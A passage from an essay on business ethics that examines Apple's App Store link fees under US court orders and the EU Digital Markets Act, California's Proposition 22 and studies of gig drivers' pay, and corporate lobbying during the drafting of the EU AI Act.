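| Through a link, no fee (since May 2025) | $0 | $0.30 | $9.70 | 28% |
| Through a link, 15% fee (Apple's proposal) | $1.50 | $0.30 | $8.20 | 15% |

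The last column shows what share of customers could give up on the way to the website before the seller would earn more by keeping them in the app. Under the 27 percent fee, losing even one customer made the link worse for the seller than selling in the app. Small developers paid lower fees, 12 percent on linked purchases and 15 percent in the app, but they too kept the same amount ($8.50) either way. The fee also hurt customers, because without it the seller can cut the web price to $8 and still keep $7.76.

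According to planning documents that the judge forced Apple to hand over, the company knew its fee would deter developers from using links. In May 2023 its staff compared two plans. The first charged no fee but restricted where links could appear and what they looked like. Apple estimated that this would cost it between hundreds of millions and billions of dollars. The second charged 27 percent and left links largely unrestricted. Apple estimated that this would cost it only tens of millions, because few developers would use the links. It adopted the fee from the second plan and the restrictions from the first. The dating company Bumble had already told Apple that payment processing cost developers well over 3 percent, which would bring the total for developers using links to more than 30 percent.

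The restrictions kept links off any page where customers could buy through Apple, and banned anything that looked like a button. Every tap on a link brought up a full-screen warning. Employees working on the warning discussed how to make it "scarier", and Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, asked them to mention that Apple's privacy and security standards did not apply to purchases on the web.

Apple argued that the seven-day limit would bring the real rate down to about 18 percent, because many purchases would be made after it expired. At that rate the seller would have kept $7.90, so the argument would have been a good one, but the judge found no evidence that Apple had relied on the calculation when it chose the fee. She also found that Apple had misled her by presenting a consultant's report from January 2024 as the basis for a decision it had made in July 2023.

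### What "prohibit" means

On 30 April 2025 Gonzalez Rogers held Apple in contempt of court and banned it from charging anything on linked purchases. She found that a finance vice-president had lied under oath, and asked federal prosecutors to consider a criminal case. She also found that Cook had made the decision to charge the fee. The finance chief had argued for it, and Phil Schiller, the executive who had sat through the whole trial, had argued against it.

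Apple argues that the 2021 order did not cover commissions, and that a court should not punish anyone for violating the "spirit" of an order. The federal appeals court rejected this in December 2025. It reasoned that a high enough charge prohibits something as effectively as a ban, and cited an 1819 case in which the Supreme Court stopped Maryland from taxing a national bank because the power to tax includes the power to destroy. But it thought a permanent ban on every fee went too far. Under its ruling, Apple may recover the genuine costs of linked purchases and some compensation for the intellectual property they use, but nothing for security and privacy features. It cannot collect anything until the judge approves a rate.

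Apple's argument about fair notice is serious, because people should be able to tell from an order what it forbids. The argument is weaker for Apple's restrictions on links, since the appeals court held that banning real buttons and dictating the wording violated the letter of the order. Part of the contempt finding could therefore survive even if the Supreme Court rules that violating only the spirit of an order is not contempt.

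On 30 June 2026, the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal over App Store contempt finding*). In August, a brief pause in the lower-court proceedings expired and Apple proposed a 15 percent commission, according to Law360's *Supreme Court's Apple App Store Pause Lifted After 24 Hours*. Indie Tooling's *Apple's link-out fee is at the Supreme Court. Run your numbers* (2026) gives the other proposed rates as 10 percent for subscription renewals and 5 percent for small developers. Epic says that Apple's own figures support a fee of zero. The justices will hear argument on 11 January 2027. Apple collects nothing on linked purchases in the United States until the lower-court judge approves a rate.

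### Europe's attempt to write the terms

The EU addressed the same problem through legislation. Its Digital Markets Act imposes duties on very large platforms, called gatekeepers, and the European Commission designated Apple as one in September 2023. Apple must let developers, free of charge, tell customers about offers outside the App Store and steer them there to buy. According to Perkins Coie's *European Commission Finds Apple's Steering Practices Breach DMA*, the Commission reads this as a duty to make steering possible, not merely to avoid obstructing it. That goes further than the American order, which only barred Apple from "prohibiting" links.

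Apple first responded, in January 2024, by allowing rival app stores in the EU and adding a new charge. Under the new terms, developers paid €0.50 for each user's first installation of an app in a year, after the first million. The developer of a free app with three million such installations would owe €1 million a year even if the app earned nothing. Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026), an analysis by China's state news agency, describes a pattern in which Apple accompanied each concession with new terms that helped it keep its position.

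In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for breaking the steering duty, a decision that Munch (2025), in *European Commission fines Apple and Meta for not complying with the DMA*, summarises. It rejected the argument that the law was too new for a fine. After further negotiations, Apple (2026) announced a single set of EU terms, which took effect on 1 October. They abolish the charge per installation. Most developers qualify for a reduced rate, mainly because they are small. This is what a seller keeps from a €10 subscription, assuming that outside payment processing costs 3 percent:

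| How the customer pays | Standard rate | Reduced rate |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's In-App Purchase | €7.40 | €8.50 |
| Another payment system inside the app | €7.70 | €8.70 |
| A link to the seller's website | €8.20 | €8.70 |
| In an app from outside the App Store | €9.20 | €9.20 |

A large seller now gains 80 cents from a link, whereas it gained nothing under the American fee of 2024. A small seller gains only 20 cents, and loses that gain if more than about 2 percent of customers give up on the way to the website. Sellers keep the most when they distribute apps outside the App Store, but a rival store may take its own cut, and Apple still inspects the apps.

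The Commission welcomed the terms and said it would monitor how Apple applies them. Xinhua also quotes the head of Aptoide, a rival app store, who called the announcement one of the most significant changes since the law took effect. In the blog post *New EU App Store Terms to Comply With DMA*, software developer Tsai (2026) suggests that the EU "got tricked or surrendered". A commenter he quotes thinks the law entitles developers to reach iPhone users without any contract with Apple, and complains that Apple "retains ultimate control". This complaint is about who sets the terms, so it would stand even if Apple cut its fees to 1 percent.

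### Power that nobody can contest

The philosopher Philip Pettit gives the most developed version of this complaint in *Republicanism* (1997), where he argues that a person can be unfree even if nobody interferes with them. His example is a slave whose kindly master never beats them or gives a cruel order, but could do so tomorrow, so the slave has to keep the master in a good mood. Pettit calls this domination, the power to interfere in another's choices at will. A kinder master would still dominate the slave, whose good treatment would still depend on the master's wishes. A government can avoid dominating the people it governs if they can control and contest what it does, for example through elections and courts.

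On this view, Apple could dominate developers while treating them well. In November 2020, three months after Epic sued, Apple announced that it would halve the commission for small developers to 15 percent. Those developers were better off, but they had no vote on the change and no right to the lower rate. In 2021, Apple settled a class action by developers and promised to keep the lower rate for at least three years. This gave small developers something closer to a right, because Apple could no longer withdraw the rate at will.

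Elizabeth Anderson's *Private Government* (2017) makes a related argument about employers. Anderson argues that anyone who can give orders and back them with penalties is governing, and that a government is private when the people it governs have no say in how it operates and cannot demand that it consider their interests. Many companies govern their employees this way. Apple similarly sets rules for the App Store, inspects apps and can remove them, and it runs the board that hears developers' appeals against rejection. The comparison is imperfect because an employer may control someone's clothes, speech and toilet breaks, while Apple controls only the developer's product. But for a developer whose whole income comes from one app, removal is much like being fired.

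Apple's power can be contested, since Epic took it to court and won part of its case. But Epic had a fortune to spend, and more than three and a half years passed between the judgment and the order that made Apple comply. For fifteen months of that time, Apple had replaced a ban with a fee that had nearly the same effect. Apple did this by changing its own terms, without having to lobby a legislature or, like the companies behind California's Proposition 22, persuade voters.

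### Security, investment and the other phone

Apple's security argument is strongest for inspecting apps. Malicious software can empty a bank account, and ordinary people can't examine code. Apple also points out that no store operator supervises an app distributed from a website. Its EU terms stop children under 13 from following payment links, to protect them from scams. Someone should do these checks, and Apple is well placed to do them.

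The argument doesn't justify everything that Apple has defended with it. In the American case, Apple said that the warning screen and the ban on links that log customers in automatically protected users, but the judge found these reasons pretextual. Apple required no warning when an app sent customers away to pay for physical goods, and it allowed such links for other purposes. Any developer could see these inconsistencies, but only Apple's internal documents showed that employees had meant the warning to put customers off. Even a sincere rule-maker might overrate the security benefits of a rule that earns it money, which is a good reason for someone else to check them.

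Apple's second defence is that it built the phone, the operating system and the tools that developers use, and deserves a return. Charging a percentage also helps newcomers, since the developer of a free app pays only the registration fee. The judge accepted that Apple could charge something, but she rejected the 30 percent rate, which Apple had never tied to the value of its intellectual property. She also found that the store's profit margin was about 75 percent. In June 2023 an Apple employee wrote that a lower fee on links would have no better justification than 27 percent and "just makes us less money". Apple's investment entitles it to a return, but that leaves open how large the return should be and who should decide. Most companies decide this for themselves, and nobody calls it domination when a baker sets the price of bread, because customers can go to another baker.

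The argument therefore depends on whether people can leave. Pettit himself thinks that ordinary buying and selling need not dominate anyone, and Apple can say that nobody has to buy an iPhone. Anderson compares the similar claim that workers can always quit to denying that Mussolini was a dictator because Italians could emigrate. For phone buyers, the comparison is unfair to Apple, since changing phones is much easier than changing countries. Epic also failed to prove at trial that customers were locked in. But people can only leave over prices they know about, and Apple's ban on steering hid those prices, so Apple could not consistently rely on customers' freedom to choose.

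Developers are in a worse position, because they cannot choose which phones their customers own. Suppose a developer sells $60,000 a year of subscriptions to iPhone users, and a quarter of them would follow the developer to a website if the app left the store. After processing costs, leaving would bring in about $14,550. Staying would bring in more unless Apple's commission passed 75 percent. Apple would never charge so much, since developers would stop making apps and customers would buy other phones. But that threat limits Apple only if many developers would leave together. The main alternative is Google's store for Android phones, which had the same 30 percent headline rate at the time of the trial.

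The argument from domination therefore works better for developers than for phone buyers. It does not imply that Apple should charge nothing. A rate that a court approves after hearing both sides could be higher than one Apple chose alone and still be easier to accept. Public rule-makers can also be remote or negotiate mainly with the company they regulate, as critics suspect happened in Brussels. Replacing Apple's decision with the Commission's therefore helps only if developers can challenge the Commission's decision too.

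### Epic and the developers who complied

Epic chose to break a contract it had signed and kept the money that players paid, and the court ordered it to pay damages. Epic could have sued without breaking the contract, as a group of other developers had in 2019. Its plan also hurt American players who had no part in the dispute, since they could not get Fortnite from the App Store until May 2025. Apple shares responsibility for that because it refused to let Epic back in after the 2021 judgment, though by then it had good reason not to trust Epic.

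Epic's motives were partly commercial. Cheaper links on iPhones would send customers to its own store, and a 12 percent commission is what one would expect from a challenger to a larger rival. Epic also paid console makers 30 percent without suing them, on the ground that they sell their hardware at little or no profit. None of this makes its complaint about Apple false. A better test than its motives is whether Epic would accept the same rule for itself. It does fairly well on this, because its store has let developers take their own payments for items sold inside games. The risk is that Epic would behave like Apple if it became as powerful, which is a reason to write rules that bind any dominant store.

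By pursuing its own interest, Epic also helped others. Epic Games (2026) has told the Supreme Court that Apple suppressed competition for over a decade, a complaint that many smaller companies could make but few could afford to pursue. Apple objects that the order protects millions of developers who never sued. The appeals court answered that Epic benefits when other developers' customers can reach its store, so an order covering Epic alone would not have fixed the harm.

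Small developers who paid Apple's commission and kept quiet did nothing wrong. Their customers owned iPhones, the contract was not negotiable, and linking to a web checkout saved them nothing, so it was not a real alternative. They can do somewhat more now, at least in the United States, where they can add a link and tell customers the web price. Some developers did more even before they had these options. Ben Simon, who runs the fitness-app company Down Dog, testified in 2024 that Apple's restrictions stopped him from showing customers both ways to subscribe on one screen, as he did on Android. He could not have changed the rule himself, but his evidence helped the judge understand its effects.

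## Proposition 22 in California: companies that wrote the law they work under

Apple could write the terms of its own store. Uber and Lyft also set fares and driver pay, but whether drivers are employees depends on state law, which the companies could not change alone. In 2020, they and other app companies drafted a law exempting themselves from California's employment rules and asked voters to pass it.

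### From AB 5 to the ballot

Employees in California have a right to the minimum wage, overtime, rest breaks, paid sick leave and unemployment insurance, but independent contractors do not. In 2018, in a case about the delivery company Dynamex, the state supreme court made it harder to call a worker a contractor. A company now had to prove that the worker was free from its control, did work outside its usual business, and ran an independent business of the same kind. Uber would struggle to prove the second point, since it sells rides and its drivers provide them.

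The Legislature wrote this test into a 2019 law, AB 5, which took effect in January 2020. Uber and Lyft kept treating their drivers as contractors. That October an appeals court ordered them to stop, but the order had not taken effect by the November election. The judges had "little doubt" that legislators had expected the drivers to become employees, according to the California Supreme Court's account in *Castellanos v. State of California* (2024).

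Uber, Lyft, DoorDash, Instacart and Postmates already had another way to keep their drivers as contractors. They had collected enough signatures to put a proposed law, Proposition 22, on the ballot, as California allows. Under the measure, a driver is a contractor as long as the company lets them choose their hours, refuse requests, work for rivals and hold other jobs. It lets the companies keep setting prices, although most independent businesses set their own.

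Instead of employees' rights, the measure gave drivers a pay guarantee, accident insurance and a health subsidy (Jacobs, Reich and colleagues, 2024, *Gig Passenger and Delivery Driver Pay in Five Metro Areas*). The guarantee is 120 percent of the local minimum wage plus 30 cents a mile, a rate that rises with inflation. It covers only engaged time, from accepting a request to dropping off the passenger or order, so drivers earn nothing between requests. If a driver's pay over two weeks falls short, the company must make up the difference. To get the larger health subsidy, drivers need 25 engaged hours a week for one company, which takes about 37 hours of work if they spend a third of that time waiting.

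The Legislature can amend the measure only with a seven-eighths majority in each house, and only in ways that further its purpose. Eleven of the 80 Assembly members, or six of the 40 senators, can therefore block a change. The measure also defines any change to the section on contractor status as contrary to its purpose, so even a unanimous Legislature would need voters' approval to make drivers employees.

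California's constitution bars legislators from amending a voter-initiated law on their own unless that law permits it. The seven-eighths rule, which critics treat as the companies' most brazen clause, therefore gave the Legislature slightly more power than it would have had if Proposition 22 had not mentioned amendments. But the companies could have let a simple majority fix any mistakes, and they chose a threshold that hardly any amendment could reach.

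### A $200 million campaign

By election night, supporters had reported $202.9 million in contributions and opponents $19.7 million, according to Ballotpedia's *California voters approve Prop 22, define rideshare drivers as independent contractors* (2020). The opponents' money came mostly from unions. The final total for both sides was $224.3 million, making this the most expensive ballot measure campaign in California up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Billions have been spent on California's ballot measure battles*.

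The companies could also message drivers and customers through their apps, a channel no union could match. They warned that they might leave California, raise prices or cut jobs if the measure failed. In mid-September, 39 percent of likely voters supported it, 36 percent opposed it and 25 percent were undecided. By late October, KQED reported, 46 percent supported it and 42 percent opposed it. The measure passed with 58.6 percent of the vote. Opposition had barely changed since October, so almost all of the remaining undecided voters seem to have sided with the companies.

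The money probably helped, but it was not the only influence. Undecided voters usually reject ballot measures because a no vote keeps things as they are. Mark DiCamillo, who ran the polls, pointed out in the Los Angeles Times' *How Uber and Lyft persuaded California to vote their way* (2020) that this time a yes vote kept drivers' status as it was. Spending also has limits, since 60 percent of voters in San Francisco, where the companies have their headquarters, voted no.

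### The court ruling and the drivers' union

Drivers and a union sued to overturn the measure, arguing that it unlawfully limited the Legislature's power over workers' compensation, the insurance system for injuries at work. In July 2024 the state supreme court unanimously rejected this argument, holding that voters share that power. The court did not decide whether the Legislature could later bring drivers back into the system, or whether the measure was fair.

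As passed, the measure required the same seven-eighths vote for any law on drivers' collective bargaining, Capital & Main reported. The appeals court had already struck that part down in 2023, so an ordinary majority could pass such a law. Federal law gives contractors no right to form a union, but in 2025 the Legislature created a state system in which drivers can bargain while remaining contractors.

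Uber and Lyft supported that law as part of a deal. According to the law firm Proskauer, the governor announced in August 2025 that the companies and the Service Employees International Union (SEIU) backed both it and a bill to reduce the insurance required for crashes with uninsured or under-insured motorists. The deal gave the companies cheaper insurance and the union a way to organise drivers. Passengers and drivers injured by such motorists bear part of the cost.

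The new union needed signatures from only 30 percent of active drivers, and the state labour board certified it on 9 September 2026. Leathley (2026) reported in *California's Lyft and Uber drivers union is official* that at the end of that month the union was planning to survey drivers before bargaining for a first contract. Aere (2026) reported in *California Uber, Lyft drivers set to form union* that some drivers did not want the union. In *Recognition Under AB 1340 Is One Step* (2026), Rideshare Drivers United, an older group that had fought Proposition 22, expressed respect for the organisers but warned that drivers would need much more than bargaining. Fong (2026) asks in *Two Paths for Rideshare Organizing* whether drivers can organise successfully without employee status, a question that a first contract will partly answer.

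### Why the pay studies disagree

Before the vote, Ken Jacobs and Michael Reich of the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that drivers would earn $5.64 an hour under Proposition 22. Christopher Thornberg and colleagues at UC Riverside estimated $27.58 in a study that Lyft and DoorDash commissioned, according to IVN. The state's nonpartisan Legislative Analyst's Office put most drivers' earnings at $11 to $16 an hour after expenses, according to IVN's *After Gig Companies' Proposition 22 Win, Labor Groups Vow Challenges*.

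The two university figures measure different things. Jacobs and Reich calculated what the guarantee was worth to a driver who earned nothing above it, while Thornberg estimated what drivers would earn on average. The companies' coalition, Protect App-Based Drivers & Services, fairly objected in *Prop 22 would lead to hourly earnings well above California's minimum wage* that many drivers already earned more than the guarantee, but a guarantee matters most to drivers who don't.

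Thornberg's figure has a different weakness because it relies on earnings in Seattle, where drivers made more than in most of California. In their reply, *The Effects of Proposition 22 on Driver Earnings*, Jacobs and Reich (2020) calculated from Uber's projections that Californian drivers earned about $22 an hour before costs. Thornberg also left out most of the cost of owning a car and the cost of driving between passengers.

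Later studies used real data from after the vote. The coalition commissioned two of them, which used records from DoorDash, Instacart, Lyft and Uber. *An Analysis of App-Based Drivers in California* (Osman and Maury-Holmes, 2022) found average earnings of $25.17 per engaged hour without tips and $34.46 with them. *Economic Impact of App-Based Rideshare and Delivery Network Platforms in California, 2023* (Lewin, Hamm and Kim, 2025) put the 2023 figures at $28.91 and $37.40. Both studies state that they leave out waiting time and drivers' costs.

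Jacobs and colleagues, with funding from the Ford Foundation, used two weeks of trip records from January 2022 that 1,088 drivers in five metropolitan areas had uploaded to Gridwise, an earnings-tracking app. The table applies both methods to one hour of a typical Californian passenger driver's working day, before tips. A middle column uses the 30 cents a mile that the companies preferred.

| | Engaged time, no costs | All working time, 30 cents a mile | All working time, 58.5 cents a mile |
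|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes counted in an hour at work | about 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Earnings per counted hour | $32.22 | $21.61 | $21.61 |
| Cost of about 24 miles | left out | $7.26 | $14.03 |
| Hourly pay | $32.22 | $14.35 | $7.58 |

The study puts median pay after costs at $7.12, which differs from median pay minus median costs because medians of separate quantities do not subtract exactly. The minimum wage in Los Angeles was $15, so this driver earned slightly less than that even at the companies' cost rate.

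The guarantee did little for passenger drivers. For the same hour, it provided $12 for 40 engaged minutes, at 120 percent of the Los Angeles minimum wage, and $5 for about 17 engaged miles. The driver had already earned more than this $17 total, so the company owed no extra payment. Only 5 percent of Uber's passenger drivers received an extra payment, against 66 percent of DoorDash's drivers. The guarantee did help people who delivered food, who typically earned $13.62 an hour in California, after costs and with tips, compared with $9.87 in the other areas.

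The companies have an argument for ignoring waiting time, because someone with the app open may be at home or waiting for two companies at once. Jacobs and colleagues accounted for the overlap by adding up each driver's earnings across apps within a shift. They also compared waiting drivers to firefighters, who are paid between fires. A driver circling the airport is plainly working, though time spent waiting at home is harder to classify.

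Which cost estimate is right depends on the driver. The 58.5 cents was the federal tax rate for business driving, and it includes insurance, depreciation and other costs of owning a car. For someone who would own the same car anyway and drives three hours a week, working for the apps adds only part of that cost. Lewin and colleagues found that 69 percent of drivers averaged under five engaged hours a week on any one app. But in the Berkeley data, people who drove at least 32 hours a week made 49 percent of the passenger trips, and the full rate is closer to what driving costs these full-time drivers.

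Lewin and colleagues also estimated pay after costs by assuming that costs were 10 percent of earnings. For the passenger driver in the table, that assumption puts costs at about 10 cents a mile including tips, well below even the lowest rate in the 2020 dispute. Berkeley's sample has a weakness too, since people who track their pay with an app may not be typical drivers. Still, its earnings figures do not look artificially low, since Uber's own published figure for late 2023, after Jacobs and colleagues converted it to engaged time, was about 10 percent lower.

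### What voters and drivers wanted

A Capitol Weekly survey of 23,500 people who voted by post found that 40 percent of yes voters thought they were ensuring drivers a livable wage. Paul Mitchell, who ran the survey, concluded that the companies had "co-opted the best message of the no side". The measure did contain a wage guarantee, so some of these voters may have understood it correctly, but the finding suggests that many wanted to help drivers and had not noticed that employees' rights were worth more.

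Voters could have found out what Proposition 22 would mean for drivers. The official summary in the California Secretary of State's *Prop 22* said that drivers "would not get standard benefits and protections that businesses must provide employees". In the argument printed beside it, opponents accused the companies of "writing their own exemption" to the law.

Most drivers seem to have preferred contractor status. In the survey that Osman and Maury-Holmes used, 75 percent did, and 82 percent were satisfied with the work. The companies' coalition had commissioned their study, but The Rideshare Guy, a website for drivers, found similar views among its Californian readers in 2020, with 68.8 percent wanting to remain contractors and 11.5 percent wanting to be employees. Most drivers also supported the measure itself. According to Uber (2021), 72 percent of Californian drivers backed it in surveys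 before the vote. The next year, Protect App-Based Drivers & Services (2021) read drivers a short description of it and found 87 percent support.

Researchers who asked about particular benefits found less one-sided views. Drivers and couriers in San Francisco valued fair pay and employment protections as much as flexible hours, according to UC Santa Cruz (2020), though its sample included unusually many full-time workers. Drivers can want all three, but those asked to choose only between "contractor" and "employee" have to guess how companies would treat employees, and the companies had told them to expect shifts and job cuts. Employment law does not require fixed shifts, but a company that had to pay for waiting time would have a reason to limit who could work when.

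### Friedman's conditions

People who quote Friedman's defence of profit often leave out its conditions. In his 1970 essay for the *New York Times Magazine*, he wrote that staying within the rules of the game meant engaging in "open and free competition without deception or fraud". He also expected executives to respect society's basic rules, "both those embodied in law and those embodied in ethical custom".

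AB 5 applied throughout 2020, and by the appeals court's reading Uber and Lyft were breaking it for most of that year, before Proposition 22 took effect. They could legitimately appeal and campaign to change the law, but they cannot say they only followed the rules during a period when a court had to order them to comply.

It is less clear whether the campaign deceived anyone. The measure's text explained engaged time, so this was not fraud in any ordinary legal sense. However, the coalition's press release about Thornberg's study gave the guarantee as $15.60 an hour without mentioning that it excluded waiting time. For a driver who waits a third of the time, the guarantee comes to $10.40 an hour plus the mileage payment. Friedman's word was "deception", and a true figure can deceive if it leaves out what readers most need to know.

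The measure treated Uber and Lyft alike, so neither gained an advantage over the other, but it applied only to companies with an on-demand app. A traditional courier like Dynamex still had to pass the 2018 test, so the exemption gave app companies a cost advantage that did not come from serving customers better.

The companies could answer that they obeyed the rules for making rules, since anyone may propose a ballot measure. That clears them of cheating, but Friedman's defence of pursuing profit does not cover drafting the law. He could recommend it because competition turns the pursuit of profit to the public's benefit: a company that wants more customers has to offer them something better, and those who dislike the offer can go elsewhere. A political campaign has no such mechanism, so the companies' profit motive, even if it is an ordinary one, gives nobody else a reason to think the law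 is good. If the companies persuade 58 percent of voters, the drivers who voted no live under the new law too.

### Heath's market failures approach

The Canadian philosopher Joseph Heath accepts Friedman's starting point but draws stricter conclusions. In *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014), he argues that society permits companies to seek profit because competitive markets tend to use resources efficiently. Markets fail to do this when, for example, a company can push costs onto others, knows much more than its customers or faces too little competition. A company that profits from such a failure uses this permission without serving its purpose. Heath thinks companies should avoid doing so even where no law forbids it, because laws are too imprecise to cover every case. He also thinks they should not oppose regulation that corrects a specific market failure.

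Unpaid waiting looks like a failure of this kind. Suppose passengers in a city need 100 hours of engaged driving every hour, and drivers are guaranteed $18 per engaged hour.

| Drivers on the road | Company's guaranteed pay bill | Guaranteed pay per driver per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | $1,800 | $14.40 |
| 150 | $1,800 | $12.00 |

The extra 25 drivers cost the company nothing and bring cars to passengers faster, but they lower drivers' pay. If the company paid for all working time, the extra drivers would cost it $450 an hour, and it would add them only if faster pick-ups were worth that much. New York City designed its pay rule partly to give companies this incentive to limit driver numbers. Such limits reduce the flexibility drivers like, since companies have to turn drivers away at quiet times.

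Market power is another candidate. Two companies dominate the passenger business, and Jacobs and Reich cite Uber's experiments with pay in Boston and Houston as evidence that it can pay less than a competitive market would. Drivers could offset that power by bargaining together, so the clause that required a seven-eighths vote to pass bargaining laws is very hard to defend on Heath's view. It made an obvious remedy for the companies' power over pay harder to enact, and it did nothing to protect drivers' freedom to choose their hours.

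Heath's approach condemns only part of the measure, because it concerns efficiency and he leaves most questions about the fair distribution of income to the state. Some of the benefits AB 5 would have given drivers are mainly transfers from companies and passengers to workers. A company could oppose those benefits in good faith, or argue that a test the court developed for a courier firm suited casual app drivers badly. That argument supports a narrower exemption than the one the companies wrote, such as one that required pay for waiting time and did not restrict bargaining.

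### Does a majority vote settle it?

Unlike the railways in Stigler's study and the Kenyan outsourcing firms, the companies had the open consent of the electorate. Uber stressed that nearly 10 million Californians had voted for the measure. Everyone could see who was paying for the campaign, and the opponents had enough money to make their case. This makes the law legitimate, so officials and courts are right to apply it. A simple charge of capture also fails, because no official gave way to the industry.

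But a vote can make a law legitimate without making it fair, and the drivers bound by this one were a small minority. Osman and Maury-Holmes counted 1.37 million drivers in the year after the vote, some of them more than once. Even if each had been a different person and had voted, drivers would have made up about 8 percent of those voting. Voters also had to accept or reject the whole text, whereas a legislative committee could have kept the flexible hours and struck out the bargaining clause. The companies wrote the text, so they are responsible for the parts that nobody asked for.

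### Voters, riders and the drivers who said yes

Each yes voter helped make the rule, but one vote among about 17 million could hardly decide a contest that ended some three million votes apart. Like buyers of cheap shirts, voters still bear some responsibility, and they can act well more easily than shoppers can. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011) that citizens need not vote, but that those who do should have good reasons to think their choice serves the common good. By that standard, someone who knew nothing about app drivers could have left the question blank. The measure did best in rural counties such as Shasta and Glenn, where about 70 percent voted yes. These counties are far from the companies' main markets, and few people there are likely to have seen much of the work.

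Voters could have read the official summary in a minute, so ignorance is a weak excuse and they share responsibility for the result. But those who believed they were securing a decent wage meant well, and the campaign, which had ten times its opponents' money, encouraged that belief. The campaign is to blame for misleading them.

Riders had a personal interest in the vote, since employee status for drivers might have made rides more expensive or slower to arrive. Voting to keep rides cheap is not wrong in itself, but a rider who knew what drivers would lose and voted yes to save a few dollars chose that loss for them. Riders can also help drivers without a new law, by tipping. In Jacobs and colleagues' data, tips raised a delivery driver's typical hourly pay after costs from $5.93 to $13.62, but a passenger driver's only from $7.12 to $9.09.

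Of those who supported the measure, drivers had the best reasons. In the California Secretary of State's collection of ballot arguments, a disabled veteran explained that he needed work he could fit around medical appointments and study. The existing arrangement suited him, and nobody could predict the effects of changing it. Drivers had also had little success in getting a better one. KQED reports that they protested against pay cuts from 2014, but that arbitration clauses in their contracts kept their claims out of court.

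Even so, a person who drives four hours a week and has health insurance from another job gives up little by remaining a contractor, whereas a full-time driver gives up sick pay, overtime and unemployment insurance. Part-time drivers who voted yes helped decide this for both groups. They should have given some thought to full-time drivers, but they hardly deserve blame, since the companies could have drafted a measure that treated the two groups differently. The new union will face the same conflict when it bargains. Paid waiting time would help full-time drivers, but it might lead the companies to limit part-time drivers' hours.

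## The European Union's AI Act: lobbying over a law and its later delay

Companies that want to shape EU law have to persuade officials, because they cannot write a law and ask voters to pass it, as Uber and Lyft did in California. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a law. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where national governments vote, each amend the proposal, and then all three negotiate a final text in closed meetings. The AI Act went through these stages between 2021 and 2024. Journalists and campaigners used freedom of information requests to obtain many of the papers that companies sent during this process, so one can compare what the companies asked for with what became law.

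### Should the developer or the customer carry the duties?

The Commission's 2021 proposal would have regulated uses of AI rather than the technology. It would have banned a few uses, set strict duties for "high-risk" ones such as choosing whom to hire, and left most others unregulated. It had no chapter on general-purpose models, which can both write poems and rank job applicants. If a software firm had built a hiring tool on GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, the strict duties would have fallen on that firm and not on OpenAI, which made the model.

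This division has some merit, because the software firm knows what its tool is for, and a model that mostly writes poems does not need rules designed for hiring. But only the developer knows how it trained the model, and a small customer cannot correct a bias it has no way to inspect.

By 2022, governments and members of the European Parliament (MEPs) were considering duties for developers. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) describes a seven-page paper that OpenAI sent to officials that September. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. It asked legislators to drop an amendment that would have classed a system as high-risk if people might mistake its text or images for human work. It also wanted exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions and exam questions. The text Parliament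 approved in June 2023 omitted the amendment and included an exemption that an analyst at Access Now, a digital rights group, thought largely met OpenAI's wishes. OpenAI told TIME that policymakers had asked for its views.

OpenAI may have got what it wanted for other reasons. In March 2023, Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. Axel Voss, a conservative MEP, objected that this would cover many activities that were not risky, a reasonable objection whoever makes it. Lobbyists were also busy that month. *Byte by byte* (2023), a report by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 67 meetings on AI that MEPs reported in March, the most in any month that year.

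In June, Parliament settled on a separate category for "foundation models", the large models on which others build applications. Their developers would have to show how they dealt with foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights and democracy. Developers of generative models would also have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training. These rules were looser than the March proposal but much stricter than the Commission's 2021 text, which had imposed almost no requirements on developers.

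### What the large companies asked for

Companies then turned to the Commission and the national governments. By autumn 2023, senior Commission officials had reported 97 meetings on AI that year, 84 of them with industry, 12 with civil society groups and one with researchers. The group later put the corporate share of meetings for the whole year at 78 percent.

The papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained from the Swedish government contain amendments written out word for word. Meta sent governments a 134-page document laid out like the one the negotiators were using, but with Meta's own wording and reasons in the column for the agreed draft. Few civil society groups could afford to do the same.

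The companies disagreed, however, about foundation models. On 13 October 2023, Microsoft wrote that the Act should cover only the most capable ones. Four days later, the press reported that negotiators were considering a special tier for such models, so Microsoft seems to have known about the talks before the public did. Google wanted the negotiators to reject that tier and compared it to regulating how a factory builds a car when a crash test would be enough.

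### France, Germany, Italy and two start-ups

At a meeting of Council officials on 9 November, France, Germany and Italy opposed legal duties for foundation models. Parliament's representatives left two hours early, according to Tech Policy Press' *Will disagreement over foundation models put the EU AI Act at risk?*. The three countries then produced a joint paper, which Reuters' *Germany, France and Italy reach agreement on future AI regulation* (2023) quotes as supporting "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". According to The Decoder, the codes would bind companies that signed them, but there would be no sanctions at first.

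Two European developers had a direct interest in this. Three French researchers had founded Mistral that spring, and it had about 20 employees. Cédric O, France's digital minister until 2022, led its lobbying. As a minister he had called for more regulation of AI, and in 2023 he helped organise an open letter from 150 European companies against Parliament's text. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million, and France's transparency authority had barred him from lobbying his former government colleagues. It cites criticism from French senators, but no ruling that he broke the ban.

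Aleph Alpha, a German start-up, had 12 meetings with ministers and state secretaries between June and November 2023. It argued in its lobbying papers that the law should regulate applications and not models, which became the three governments' position. In France, Stanislas Polu, the founder of another start-up, dined with President Macron. He wrote afterwards that for the first time in his life he had said something one week and seen the head of state announce a policy based on it the next.

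The Decoder reports that an earlier idea would have made the code binding only on the largest providers, mostly American ones. The three governments objected that customers might then trust smaller European providers less, even though the idea would have exempted those providers. They seem to have wanted rules that everyone could sign and that were light enough for Mistral.

Parliament rejected self-regulation, and negotiators reached a deal in December 2023 after 36 hours of talks. The Act, which became law in 2024, treats these requests very differently.

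| Request | Who made it | What the 2024 Act does |
|---|---|---|
| Do not class general-purpose AI as high-risk by default | OpenAI, 2022 | Grants it, with separate and lighter duties for developers |
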